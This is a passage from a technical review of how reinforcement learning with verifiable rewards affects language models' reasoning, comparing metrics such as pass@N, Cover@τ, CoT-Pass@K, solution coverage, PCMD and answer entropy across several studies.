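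Suppose model A has a 50% chance of solving each problem on any attempt, while model B always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 0.5, but A has a higher pass@N for every N above 1. Cover@τ shows A's disadvantage at thresholds above 0.5, where A covers none of the problems and B still covers half. At thresholds above zero and up to 0.5, A covers all the problems and B covers half.

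If one model's Cover@τ is at least as high as another's at every threshold, its pass@N is at least as high at every N. Two models' pass@N curves can therefore cross only if their Cover@τ curves do. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* also bounds the number of crossings by counting sign changes.

### Which methods change rank

Dragoi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with five methods and tested the resulting models on problems that differed from the training problems. Besides GRPO, they used PPO, an older algorithm that trains a second model to estimate rewards, and GSPO, which adjusts GRPO to work on whole responses instead of single tokens. The other two methods are meant to encourage exploration. KL-Cov restrains updates on the tokens most responsible for falling entropy, and GRPO-Unlikeliness gives a larger reward for correct solutions to which the model assigns low probability.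 The table shows Cover@τ in percent, both as an average over five OMEGA tasks and for one integration task from Reasoning Gym, another collection of generated problems.

| Method | OMEGA, τ = 0.2 | OMEGA, τ = 0.8 | Reasoning Gym, τ = 0.2 | Reasoning Gym, τ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 14.94 | 1.10 | 55.67 | 39.67 |
| GRPO | 22.66 | 11.98 | 66.00 | 48.67 |
| GSPO | 20.26 | 15.36 | 57.67 | 48.00 |
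| PPO | 22.66 | 13.68 | 60.00 | 55.67 |
| KL-Cov | 33.58 | 23.34 | 62.00 | 56.33 |
| GRPO-Unlikeliness | 20.94 | 11.94 | 51.67 | 34.00 |

On OMEGA, GSPO rises from fifth at τ = 0.2 to second at τ = 0.8, while GRPO falls from joint second to fourth. On Reasoning Gym, GRPO falls from first to third, and KL-Cov moves into first. KL-Cov is first on OMEGA at both thresholds and on pass@1, so its advantage there doesn't depend on the choice of τ. Some of the other gaps are too small to support a ranking, such as the 0.04 points between GRPO and GRPO-Unlikeliness on OMEGA, and the table doesn't show how much results vary across repeated training runs.

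The table doesn't include pass@N at large N, but the curves for one OMEGA task do. On that task's unfamiliar probability questions, the starting checkpoint clearly beat the trained models when N was large. It also scored well on Cover@τ for thresholds below 0.01, but its score fell sharply once τ reached 0.025.

Thresholds of 0.2 and 0.8 work well for judging reliability but poorly for judging exploration. A problem that a model solves by sound reasoning one time in ten counts as unsolved at both, though such problems are where a method that explores more might be expected to help. A threshold just above the rate of random guessing would count more of them as solved. For AIME that rate is 0.001, and a model with twice that success rate would solve a problem only about twice in 1,024 attempts, so distinguishing it from random guessing takes thousands of attempts per problem. Even with that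 many attempts, Cover@τ can't separate a rare insight from an equally rare guess, because both have the same p, so someone has to read the reasoning to tell them apart.

### Inspecting rare correct answers by hand

Yue and colleagues checked the reasoning on the problems most likely to have been solved by luck. For each model, they took the GSM8K questions that it answered correctly in some attempts but fewer than 5 percent, and read every rollout that reached the right answer. The base model had 25 such questions, and 24 had at least one rollout with correct reasoning. The trained model also had 25, and 23 had at least one.

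The researchers made a similar check on AIME 2024, after removing problems that looked easy to guess. They had Qwen2.5-7B answer each problem many times without reasoning, and discarded those it got right occasionally but in fewer than about 5 percent of attempts. This left 18 of the 30 problems. The base model solved seven of these only rarely, and five of the six that the researchers could judge had at least one sound rollout. For the trained model, four of six did.

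The GSM8K result is fairly strong evidence that most rare successes on school mathematics are genuine for both models. The AIME sample is too small to support a firm conclusion, since five out of six is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 36 percent to nearly 100 percent at the 95 percent confidence level. The filter also removed the problems on which guessing was most likely, so the result can't show how much guessing inflated the scores on all 30. But the curves on the remaining 18 followed much the same pattern as before, so guessable problems weren't needed to produce a crossing.

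People can also disagree about what counts as correct reasoning. Yue and colleagues present one of the base model's AIME solutions as an example of a correct solution. In its final calculation, the model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024, then works out 437 + 2 × 234 as 805 instead of 905. Both results are 100 too low, so the errors cancel when the model subtracts one from the other, and it reaches the right answer, 73. The method is sound, but a strict marker would reject the solution.

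Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, had human annotators reject right answers that rested on skipped steps, faulty logic, misunderstood concepts or calculation errors, including errors that cancelled out. They tested Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct on 90 AIME problems and compared pass@N with best-of-N, in which a second model picks one of the N attempts to submit. Pass@N was much higher under automatic marking, but the gap narrowed when people checked the reasoning, because more of the successes counted by pass@N had flawed reasoning.

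Flawed successes were also more common on harder benchmarks, and general-purpose models had them more often than models specialised in mathematics. A model can therefore score higher on pass@N than another simply because its wrong reasoning reaches right answers more often. Wang and colleagues did not test models that reason at length before answering, so their rates may not hold for recent RLVR models.

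### CoT-Pass@K

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduce CoT-Pass@K in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. The measure, named after the "chain of thought" that leads to an answer, uses the usual pass@N estimate but counts a rollout as correct only if both its reasoning and its answer are right. If four of 16 rollouts reach the right answer but only one does so by sound reasoning, pass@8 is 0.96 and CoT-Pass@8 is 0.50.

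They applied CoT-Pass@K to Qwen2.5-32B and DAPO-Qwen-32B, the version trained with DAPO, using up to 1,024 attempts. On ordinary pass@N, the base model caught up with the trained one and in places overtook it, as Yue and colleagues had found. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model scored clearly higher at every N on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. In one lucky answer, the base model reached the correct result, 480, even though it assumed that a rhombus was a square and placed the crossing point of its diagonals on a curve, when the problem put that point at the origin.

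Wen and colleagues conclude that RLVR improves reasoning and that pass@N hides the improvement, but their evidence supports a narrower claim. The improvement is clear for one pair of models on two of the five benchmarks, and those two have only 30 problems each. It is less apparent on MATH500 and AMC23. Minerva shows no improvement, which they attribute to its physics questions and free-form answers. AIME 2025 is the best evidence because it appeared after the base model's training data was collected, so the model can't have memorised the answers.

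The result also depends on the judge, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter reasoning model. It checked each solution three times, and Wen and colleagues report results under three rules, which require a solution to pass at least one check, a majority, or all three. Wen and colleagues checked some of the verdicts by hand but did not measure the judge's error rate. They report that at least one of the three rules gave the right verdict in every difficult case they studied. This is weak evidence that the judge is accurate, because whenever the checks disagree, the strictest and loosest rules give opposite verdicts and one of them has to be right.

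Large N also gives a judge more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a model reaches the right answer to a problem 50 times, always by flawed reasoning, and the judge wrongly approves 10 percent of flawed solutions on each check. If its errors are independent, the chance of accepting at least one of the 50 solutions is 5 percent when all three checks must approve a solution, but 76 percent when two approvals are enough. But a model that misses an error once may well miss it again, so repeated checks probably help less than this.

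If the base model has more flawed solutions, wrong approvals would mostly help it, so they don't threaten Wen and colleagues' conclusion, but wrong rejections could. Their instructions to the judge list missing steps as an error, so it may reject a sound solution for being brief, which would lower the score of whichever model explains less. Wang and colleagues compared three earlier models, including GPT-4o, with human annotators and found all three poor at spotting flawed reasoning behind right answers. The judge in Wen and colleagues' study is newer and built for reasoning, so it may be better, but only a comparison with human verdicts on both models' solutions would show that.

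Wen and colleagues also give a theoretical argument that GRPO will, on average, raise the probability of rollouts with sound reasoning if such reasoning reaches the right answer more often than flawed reasoning does. But a rollout with flawed reasoning still earns the full reward if its answer is right. When they repeated DAPO's training, accuracy on most of the easier training questions was close to 100 percent after 180 steps, but a substantial fraction of the responses contained flawed reasoning.

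### How large N should be

Researchers who worry about lucky guesses prefer a small N. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* recommends values between 2 and 32, and argues that larger values also add noise and blur the differences between models. Its results don't show that blurring within this range, since its method's lead over others widened as N grew to 32.

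A limit of 32 attempts also leaves some benchmarks open to guessing. On AIME, a random guesser would solve only 3 percent of problems within 32 attempts. But the same paper reports pass@32 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions that normally offer four options, where a random guesser would score 99.99 percent. The best model in the paper scored 84.85 percent. If the questions were posed in the usual way, this score mainly reflects how often the model varied its choice, and is weak evidence that it could work out the answers.

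A larger N is useful because a small one can miss the point at which a base model overtakes its trained version. *Deep Dense Exploration for LLM Reinforcement Learning via Pivot-Driven Resampling* (2026) compared a base model with its GRPO-trained version on GSM8K. The trained model scored higher at N = 32 (84.6 to 82.0 percent) but lower at N = 64 (86.8 to 87.7) and N = 128 (88.4 to 91.4). Lucky guesses are unlikely to explain this reversal, because many of the rare GSM8K successes that Yue and colleagues inspected had sound reasoning, though the models in the two studies may differ.

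*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* also supports a large N, because the losses it describes occur on problems that a model rarely solves. *Guided-RLVR* (2026) sets N by difficulty, using 128 attempts for AIME and AMC, and 16 for MATH and a coding benchmark, on the grounds that small sets of very hard problems need more attempts to show what a method can reach. It therefore uses the largest N on benchmarks with short numerical answers and a small N on code, where guessing is hardest and a large N would be safest.

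The right N also depends on the claim. Ni and colleagues treat a high pass@N as a sign that the model can learn a problem through reinforcement, but a success that appears once in 1,024 attempts would almost never appear in a training group of eight rollouts. Such a success is more useful to someone who can run and check that many attempts, unless the verifier checks only the final answer and so accepts lucky guesses. Yue and colleagues' direct-answer test could supply a baseline. A second pass@N curve for the same model answering without reasoning would show how much of the score it can reach by guessing or recall.

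## Coverage: how many of the possible solutions a model finds

Even when every success is genuine, pass@N counts a solved problem once, no matter how many ways the model can solve it. Measures of coverage can show how many of those ways a model finds, but researchers use "coverage" for four different quantities.

| What "coverage" counts | Formula |
|---|---|
| Problems solved | problems with at least one correct rollout ÷ all problems |
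| Listed solutions found | different listed solutions found ÷ all solutions on the list, averaged over problems |
| Human methods recovered (cover@n) | human methods that appear among the correct rollouts ÷ all human methods collected |
| Clusters of correct solutions (UCC@k) | sum over clusters of the chance that k rollouts include at least one from that cluster |

In *Don't Repeat Yourself*, Fithian, Skobelev and Han (2026) use "coverage" to mean problems solved, and separately measure how much the successful programs differ in structure, on a scale from 0 to 1. When they fine-tuned a model on solutions it had generated independently, coverage, measured as pass@100 on a stricter version of HumanEval, rose by 0.7 points, while the structural difference between passing programs fell from 0.072 to 0.043.

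### A puzzle with a complete list of solutions

Measuring solution coverage requires a list of every correct solution, which few tasks have. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (Zhou and Li, 2026) therefore uses Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines three or four numbers to reach a target, using each number exactly once. The player may add, subtract, multiply, divide and use parentheses. For example, if the numbers are 4, 5, 7 and 9 and the target is 24, both 4 × 7 − 9 + 5 and 4 × 9 − 7 − 5 are correct.

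A solver generates every valid expression for a problem, then merges expressions that differ only in the order or grouping of additions or multiplications, so 4 × 7 and 7 × 4 count as the same step. A second solver, which shares no code with the first, produced identical lists for 500 test problems. To score a rollout, a program converts its final expression to the same standard form and checks whether it is on the list. The method uses a fixed algebraic rule to distinguish solutions and works for every problem that has at least one. Two rollouts that reach the same expression through different reasoning count as one solution.

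Zhou and Li followed two training runs. They trained Qwen2.5-3B themselves with PPO and tested it on 150 new problems. They also tested public checkpoints of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct from a GRPO run, after removing 15 problems that might have been in its training data. Each checkpoint made 320 attempts at each problem.

| Checkpoint | pass@1 | pass@64 | pass@256 | Solution coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
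| PPO, untrained | 0.001 | 0.076 | 0.228 | 0.097 |
| PPO, step 25 | 0.005 | 0.218 | 0.416 | 0.189 |
| PPO, step 50 | 0.051 | 0.500 | 0.596 | 0.337 |
| PPO, step 75 | 0.129 | 0.482 | 0.543 | 0.283 |
| PPO, step 150 | 0.323 | 0.441 | 0.457 | 0.152 |
| PPO, step 275 | 0.285 | 0.376 | 0.385 | 0.111 |
| GRPO, step 25 | 0.121 | 0.633 | 0.750 | 0.467 |
| GRPO, step 450 | 0.429 | 0.570 | 0.621 | 0.268 |

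Between PPO steps 50 and 275, pass@1 rose from 0.051 to 0.285, while solution coverage fell by two thirds, from 0.337 to 0.111. This gain in accuracy is between fivefold and sixfold. Zhou and Li describe it as more than fiftyfold, but their table shows a fiftyfold gain only when measured from step 25. In the GRPO run, pass@1 more than tripled and coverage fell by 43 percent.

Whether the PPO run reduced coverage depends on the baseline. The untrained model's coverage was 0.097, and compared with that, training left coverage roughly unchanged. Zhou and Li start from step 50 because fewer than 3 percent of the untrained model's outputs had a valid format. That leaves fewer than ten usable answers per problem, on average, out of 320 attempts, so the untrained score is a poor measure of how many solutions the model could have written. By step 50, a program could read the answer in 24 percent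 of outputs, close to the 29 percent at step 275, which makes these two checkpoints easier to compare. But coverage also peaked at step 50, so starting there gives the largest possible fall. The table supports the claim that continued training reduced coverage, but not that the finished model finds fewer solutions than the untrained one could.

The GRPO run also shows that accuracy can improve for a while without a loss of coverage. On a separate set of 300 problems, with 64 attempts at each, pass@1 rose from 0.142 at step 25 to 0.321 at step 100, while coverage rose slightly, from 0.358 to 0.385. Coverage then fell to 0.258 at step 450.

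### Lost problems and lost solutions

An unsolved problem has a solution coverage of zero, so average coverage can fall because a model stops solving some problems or because it finds fewer solutions to those it still solves. In the PPO run, the model solved 58 problems at both step 50 and step 275, 33 only at step 50, and none only at step 275. Average coverage fell from 0.564 to 0.286 on the 58 problems and from 0.542 to zero on the 33. The 33 problems the model stopped solving account for slightly more than half of the overall fall.

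The model solved none of those 33 problems even with 2,048 attempts at each, while 64 attempts each were enough for all 33 comparison problems that it still solved. At step 275, none of its answers to the 33 unsolved problems was in a readable format, so it is unclear whether the model stopped finding the solutions or only stopped writing them in the required form.

The 58 problems solved at both steps are better evidence of narrowing. Pass@1 on them rose from 0.117 to 0.737, so the later checkpoint had about 236 correct rollouts per problem and the earlier one only 37. A comparison should normally use equal numbers of correct rollouts, because having more gives a model more chances to show different solutions. The later checkpoint had that advantage and still found only half as many different solutions.

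Sampling more randomly did not restore the lost coverage. Zhou and Li tried 20 combinations of sampling settings at step 275, and the best gave a coverage of 0.194, still well below 0.337. Supervised training of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on the solver's solutions produced a model with a coverage of 0.709 and a pass@1 of 0.333, compared with 0.268 and 0.429 at the end of the GRPO run. A model can therefore reach roughly this level of accuracy and still use most of the possible solutions, at least when its training data includes many of them.

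### Solutions the model never starts

A model can miss a solution because it never begins it or because it begins and then makes a mistake. Zhou and Li call the first a failure of access and the second a failure of execution. They group solutions by their opening, meaning the first number and operation, such as "4 ×". For any opening b,

P(solve through b) = P(start with b) × P(finish correctly, given a start with b).

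To separate the two factors, they gave the model the opening of a solution, for example "Let me try: 4 *", and let it write the rest. They counted only correct solutions that kept this opening. With the opening provided, the success rate rose from 11.3 percent at PPO step 50 to 21.2 percent at step 275. When the model had to write the opening itself, it produced such a solution in 1.8 percent of attempts at step 275. Training had therefore made the model better at finishing these solutions, although it seldom started them. In the GRPO run, providing the opening raised the success rate at step 450 from 10.4 to 18.8 percent.

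A second test took correct solutions written by the solver and compared their probability under the model at PPO steps 25 and 275. The average log-probability per token fell by 4.50 for tokens before the first operation and by 0.28 for tokens after it, so most of the change was in how the model began its solutions.

Zhou and Li conclude that the narrowing is fundamentally a failure of access. Their results support this best for openings the model had recently used. When given one of 28 openings that were fairly common at step 50 but never appeared in 320 attempts at step 275, the model succeeded 52.9 percent of the time. For a broader group of 276 unused openings, it succeeded only 8.7 percent of the time. A supplied opening also makes the puzzle easier, since on average 7 percent of possible continuations reach the target. On the 82 problems with four numbers, the model succeeded 4.9 percent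 of the time with the opening, compared with 1.3 percent for a random continuation. The model did better than chance, but it could not reliably finish most of the solutions it no longer started on its own.

### Rare solutions and the sampling budget

The pass@N formula also gives the chance of finding one particular solution in n attempts. If a model produces solution c with probability p_c on each attempt, and the problem has M listed solutions,

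expected solution coverage = (1/M) × Σ_c [1 − (1 − p_c)^n].

Suppose a problem has four solutions, which a model produces with probabilities 0.3, 0.03, 0.003 and 0.0003.

| Attempts | Expected solution coverage |
|---|---|
| 8 | 0.30 |
| 64 | 0.51 |
| 320 | 0.68 |
| 2,048 | 0.86 |

The model is the same in every row, so a coverage score means little without the number of attempts. Coverage also depends on accuracy. For rare solutions, doubling every p_c has almost the same effect as doubling n, so a model can increase its coverage just by making fewer errors, without changing how its correct rollouts are divided among solutions.

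As with unsolved problems, a solution that never appears may only be rare. To see how much they had missed with their sampling budget, Zhou and Li drew 1,024 rollouts per problem from the late PPO checkpoint and split them in half. Of 337 openings absent from the first half, 336 were also absent from the second. So most of these openings were extremely rare, if the model could still produce them at all.

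d'Aliberti and colleagues also found that larger sampling budgets helped little. They drew 512 responses per problem from GPT-5.6 Sol, and the share of known solutions it found levelled off far below 100%. In one task, the model writes a short Python function that returns a divisor for each of several numbers, and two functions count as the same solution if they return the same divisors. These problems have several hundred solutions on average, and the model found between one and four of them in 512 responses.

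### Human solutions as the list

Most mathematics problems have no complete list of solutions, so Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Rare*, use human solutions as the reference. They chose 20 difficult AIME problems and collected written solutions from textbooks, contest notes and websites, usually three to five per problem. They then merged by hand any solutions that shared a central plan. To score a model, they draw n rollouts, keep the correct ones, and match each to the human method it follows. Cover@n is the share of the human methods that appear among the correct rollouts.

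People decide which solutions are distinct, both when they merge the written solutions and when they match rollouts to them. A problem qualifies only if the researchers selected it and found human solutions to it. Cover@n measures how many of the collected human solutions a model finds, so a correct approach missing from the collection adds nothing to the score, even if it is original.

Hu and colleagues used it to test a training method that gives more weight to correct rollouts with rare strategies. During training, a larger language model sorts the rollouts by strategy, as it would in a measure of approach coverage. With 32 rollouts per problem, the trained model recovered a larger share of the human methods than its starting checkpoint on four of the 20 problems and an equal share on the other 16. On one geometry problem, the trained model found all five human methods, while the starting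 checkpoint found two.

This evidence is encouraging but limited. If neither model were better, one of them would still score higher in all four comparisons one time in eight. Hu and colleagues did not measure cover@32 for a model trained with ordinary GRPO, so the gain might come from reinforcement learning in general. Better accuracy alone would give the trained model more correct rollouts to match against the list.

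### Clusters of similar text

The unique correct count, or UCC@k, needs no list at all. Lee, Lyou and colleagues (2026), in *QUATRO*, draw 256 rollouts per problem and group the correct ones by the similarity of their text. They represent each rollout by its word counts, with more weight on words that few rollouts contain. If n is the number of rollouts and s_j is the number in cluster j,

UCC@k = Σ_j [1 − C(n − s_j, k) / C(n, k)].

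This is the usual pass@N estimate, applied to each cluster and added up. At k = 1, each cluster contributes s_j / n, so the total is the share of correct rollouts, however the clusters are drawn. At k = n, the total is the number of clusters in the whole sample. Small values of k therefore mostly reflect accuracy. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this and base their conclusions on k values of 32 and above. The measure includes every problem in a benchmark, and an unsolved problem contributes zero.

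UCC@k can differ between models that have similar pass@N. On MATH500, models trained with GRPO and with another algorithm, GPG, had almost the same pass@1 (70.0 and 69.0 percent) and pass@256 (90.0 and 90.4 percent), but the average number of clusters in 256 rollouts was 16 for GRPO and 73 for GPG. It was 97 for the training method that Lee and colleagues propose.

The measure counts each cluster as a distinct reasoning solution, but a typical MATH500 problem is unlikely to have close to 97 different approaches. Many of the clusters probably differ only in wording or in the details of a calculation. Because the clusters are based on text similarity, the measure can't distinguish a model that can use more methods from one that explains the same method in more varied language.

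The results are also less uniform than Lee and colleagues suggest. GPG had more clusters than their method on AIME 2025 (11.6 versus 10.4). Their value for OlympiadBench, another mathematics benchmark, is 15.80 at k = 32 and 11.32 at k = 64. The value given by the formula can't decrease as k grows, so 15.80 is probably a misprint.

### The chance that two correct solutions differ

d'Aliberti and colleagues wanted a measure that would not rise just because a model became more accurate. Their pairwise correct-mode diversity, or PCMD, is the probability that two correct rollouts for the same problem use different solutions. If q_c is the share of correct rollouts that use solution c,

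PCMD = 1 − Σ_c q_c².

The estimate from a sample is the share of pairs that differ. Suppose that of eight correct rollouts, five give one solution, two give another and one gives a third. Of the 28 pairs they form, 17 differ, so PCMD is 17/28, or 0.61.

The next table compares two invented models on a problem with four solutions.

| Model | Correct rollouts | Split among the four solutions | Expected different solutions in 8 attempts | PCMD |
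|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 25% each | 1.35 | 0.75 |
| B | 100% | 90% for one, 3.3% for each of the others | 1.71 | 0.19 |

Model B finds more solutions in eight attempts because every attempt is correct, although it nearly always repeats the same solution. Model A has the higher PCMD. Real models show a similar contrast. Across three difficulty levels, leading commercial models answered 99 percent of the questions correctly but had an average PCMD of 0.23. The most diverse model with fewer than two billion parameters answered 27 percent correctly and had a PCMD of 0.57.

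PCMD, however, gives little weight to rare solutions. A model that divides its correct rollouts evenly between two solutions scores 0.50, while a model that uses one solution 70 percent of the time and thirty others 1 percent each scores 0.51. Solution coverage with a large budget would clearly distinguish these two models. It is therefore suited to claims about which solutions a model can reach, while PCMD is suited to claims about how much a model repeats itself.

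The verifier applies a rule that d'Aliberti and colleagues wrote for each task to determine whether two solutions are distinct. In a meal-planning task, for instance, two plans count as the same solution if they use the same ingredients, whatever the quantities. A problem qualifies only if the model solved it at least twice, since otherwise there is no pair to compare. Two models' scores can therefore be based on different problems, and part of the gap between the scores may come from which problems each model could solve. When comparing training methods, d'Aliberti and colleagues require at least 20 qualifying problems for each model, but they usually don't require the problems to be the same.

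### Training on stored solutions

d'Aliberti and colleagues also used PCMD to test a remedy they call replay. During training, replay stores one correct example of each different solution the model finds, up to 16 per problem. It regularly trains the model to reproduce a problem's stored examples, all with equal weight, so the model trains as much on a solution it found once as on one it found a hundred times. They added replay to Dr. GRPO, which omits GRPO's division by the standard deviation, and to MaxRL, which gives correct rollouts more weight when they are rare. The gains below are averages across their tasks, measured on problems held out from training.

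| Model | Algorithm | Gain in pass@8 | Gain in PCMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Dr. GRPO | 0.337 | 0.294 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | MaxRL | 0.307 | 0.300 |
| Falcon3-1B | Dr. GRPO | 0.442 | 0.271 |
| Falcon3-1B | MaxRL | 0.133 | 0.049 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Dr. GRPO | 0.279 | 0.134 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | MaxRL | 0.154 | 0.088 |

Accuracy and diversity improved together in every row, partly because replay gave each solution equal weight. When replay instead weighted each solution by how often the model had found it, Qwen2.5-0.5B produced about 0.3 fewer different solutions per eight attempts, with similar accuracy.

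Replay can only preserve solutions the model has already found, and it was not always the best option. On the meal-planning task, a strong penalty for moving away from the starting checkpoint gave Qwen2.5-0.5B a PCMD of 0.93, compared with 0.56 for replay, and a slightly higher pass@8. The starting checkpoint was already very diverse on that task, so staying close to it was enough to preserve that diversity.

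On standard mathematics benchmarks, where the verifier checks only the final answer, replay can store just one example per problem. Adding replay to Dr. GRPO still raised pass@32 on AMC23 from 76.7 to 85.0 percent, close to the base model's 87.5 percent. This gain in problem coverage can't have come from balancing several solutions to the same problem.

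## Counting distinct answers, wordings and token choices

Few tasks have a complete list of solutions or a verifier that can distinguish them. Many RLVR papers therefore measure diversity using features that a short program can extract from any rollout, such as its final answer, words, equations or token probabilities. These measures take little compute, but each has its own rule for when two rollouts count as the same.

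| Measure | Formula | What counts as the same |
|---|---|---|
| Unique answers | number of different final answers | rollouts with the same final answer |
| Answer entropy | −Σ_j p_j log p_j, where p_j is the share of rollouts with answer j | rollouts with the same final answer |
| Distinct-n | different n-word sequences ÷ all n-word sequences | identical strings of n words |
| Self-BLEU | average overlap between each rollout's word sequences and those of the others | identical strings of one to four words |
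| Distinct equations | a rollout's equations found in no other rollout ÷ all its equations, averaged over rollouts | identical equations |
| Token entropy | −Σ_v p(v) log p(v) at each position, averaged along the rollouts, where p(v) is the probability of next token v | identical tokens |

### Final answers

Suppose a model attempts the handshake problem eight times and answers 45 in four attempts, 90 in two, and 100 and 55 in one each. It has four unique answers and, with natural logarithms, an answer entropy of 1.21. If it later answers 45 in seven of eight attempts and 90 in the other, it has two unique answers and an answer entropy of 0.38.

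Entropy is less sensitive to stray answers than a count of unique answers. If 31 of 32 rollouts agree, the one exception raises the count from one to two, but answer entropy only rises from 0 to 0.14.

### Words and equations

The two short rollouts "ten times nine is ninety" and "ten times nine gives ninety" contain six different words out of ten, so distinct-1 is 0.6, and six different word pairs out of eight, so distinct-2 is 0.75. Two copies of either one would score 0.5 on both measures, and eight copies would score 0.125, so the score depends on how many rollouts are pooled. Distinct-n also tends to fall as rollouts get longer, because longer texts repeat more phrases.

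BLEU, a score from machine translation, measures how many of a text's word sequences also appear in reference texts. Self-BLEU uses the model's other rollouts as the references. In the example, each rollout shares four of its five words and two of its four word pairs with the other. BLEU takes the geometric mean of these shares, which is 0.63 here. The usual version also includes sequences of three and four words.

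A high Self-BLEU means that rollouts are alike, so *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) subtracts it from 1 to get a diversity score. The paper does the same with Self-ROUGE, which is based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps. The two example rollouts share four of five words in order, so their Self-ROUGE is 0.8 and their diversity score is 0.2.

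All these scores count the change from "is" to "gives" as diversity, and they would also count renaming a variable from x to n. They can also make two different approaches look alike if the model explains both with the same stock phrases.

Comparing only the equations in rollouts ignores differences in the surrounding wording. *Guided-RLVR* measures the share of a rollout's equations that appear in no other rollout for the same problem, a measure taken from DIVER, an earlier training method. Suppose two rollouts both contain 10 × 9 = 90 and 90 / 2 = 45, and a third contains only 1 + 2 + … + 9 = 45. The first two score 0 and the third scores 1, for an average of 0.33.

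This measure rewards equations that occur only once, which is not the same as variety. If eight rollouts split into four pairs, each with its own approach, and both rollouts in a pair write the same equations, the score is 0, the same as for eight identical rollouts. An arithmetic slip such as 10 × 9 = 80 counts as a new equation.

On 500 MATH problems with 128 rollouts each, a model trained with *Guided-RLVR*'s method scored 0.16, compared with 0.13 for ordinary GRPO. Two other methods meant to encourage exploration scored below GRPO at every number of rollouts tested. One of them, ENT, adds a reward for token entropy, so in this test rewarding uncertain token choices did not lead to more distinct equations.

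### When mistakes count as diversity

If a problem has one right answer and a model finds it with probability p, its answer entropy has two parts:

answer entropy = h(p) + (1 − p) × (entropy of the wrong answers),

where h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) is the uncertainty over whether the model is right. Neither part depends on how many ways the model can reach the right answer.

Suppose a model's mistakes are always spread evenly over four wrong answers. Its answer entropy is 1.39 if it is right half the time and 0.46 if it is right 90 percent of the time. Answer entropy falls by two thirds even though the model still makes the same four mistakes, just less often. Greater accuracy can raise answer entropy only while the model is seldom right, because the right answer is then a rare addition to the wrong ones.

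Rath and colleagues compared GRPO with fine-tuning on the model's own shortest correct rollouts. On school mathematics, the number of unique answers per problem fell by 1.30 during GRPO and rose by 0.56 during fine-tuning. But GRPO also made the model more accurate, so there were fewer wrong answers to add to the count.

Rath and colleagues first corrected for accuracy by looking only at wrong rollouts. The share of distinct answers among these was 0.758 after GRPO and 0.769 after fine-tuning, so most of the original gap came from accuracy. But a larger set of errors usually contains more repeats, and the GRPO model made fewer errors, which raised its share. When they drew exactly four wrong rollouts per problem from each model, the shares were 0.873 and 0.898, so a small gap remained after both corrections.

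Counting final answers can't measure variety among correct rollouts to these problems, so the correct-only comparison used distinct-3, which was 15 percent lower after GRPO. The GRPO model's correct rollouts were also longer, which tends to lower distinct-3, so Rath and colleagues cut all the correct rollouts to the same maximum number of words and still found a 14 percent gap.

That check left the number of correct rollouts unequal, at about 20 out of 32 for GRPO and 18 for fine-tuning. Distinct-3 falls as the pool grows, but two extra rollouts are probably too few to explain most of the gap. The result is good evidence that the GRPO model's correct solutions were worded more alike, but it doesn't show whether they used fewer approaches.

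### Token entropy and answer entropy can move apart

Token entropy measures one next-token choice at a time and does not compare rollouts with one another. An even choice between "So" and "Thus" has an entropy of 0.69, the same as an even choice between "Count" and "Add", even if the second choice determines the approach. In a solution of 500 tokens, either choice adds only 0.0014 to the average. A model can therefore stop using an approach with almost no change in average token entropy, or raise the average just by varying its phrasing.

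*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared five RLVR models with their starting checkpoints, measuring both kinds of entropy with 32 rollouts per problem on five mathematics benchmarks. The DeepSeek models in the table had already learned from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Token entropy | Answer entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-1.5B (start) | 54.5 | 0.44 | 1.30 |
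| ProRL-1.5B | 65.4 | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek-7B (start) | 69.2 | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| AceReason-7B | 75.2 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 74.7 | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-14B (start) | 75.4 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| AceReason-14B | 79.6 | 0.14 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5-32B (start) | 43.0 | 0.18 | 1.61 |
| DAPO-32B | 61.3 | 0.29 | 0.61 |

Answer entropy fell in all five comparisons, but token entropy rose in two and fell in three. Wu and colleagues suggest that token entropy may rise because longer or more elaborate reasoning has more points where the model must choose. Length could explain the rise for DAPO-32B, whose responses grew from 1,426 to 4,989 tokens on average, but not for ProRL-1.5B, whose responses shrank from 10,422 to 6,479. The training methods may matter more, since both models were trained with measures to keep entropy from collapsing.

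Wu and colleagues interpret the fall in answer entropy as a collapse onto fewer distinct solutions. For the two 7B models, greater accuracy could explain the whole fall, since DeepSeek-14B, measured before any of this reinforcement learning, was about as accurate and had about the same answer entropy. ProRL-1.5B is better evidence of narrowing, because it was less accurate than DeepSeek-7B yet had a lower answer entropy. But most of these problems have one right answer, so the narrowing was mainly among wrong answers. Wu and colleagues also count all unfinished rollouts as a single answer, which affects the figures.

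Wu and colleagues base their main conclusion, that RLVR rarely takes a model beyond what its starting checkpoint can do, on a different measurement. They drew thousands of rollouts per problem and counted what each model could solve. The second version of ProRL-1.5B gained 48 items and lost 175. They call these items correct completions, but each language model's counts on mathematics add up to 1,547, the number of problems in the six benchmarks. The counts therefore show that the model solved fewer problems overall, but not how many solutions it has for each problem.

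### Does GRPO raise or lower token entropy?

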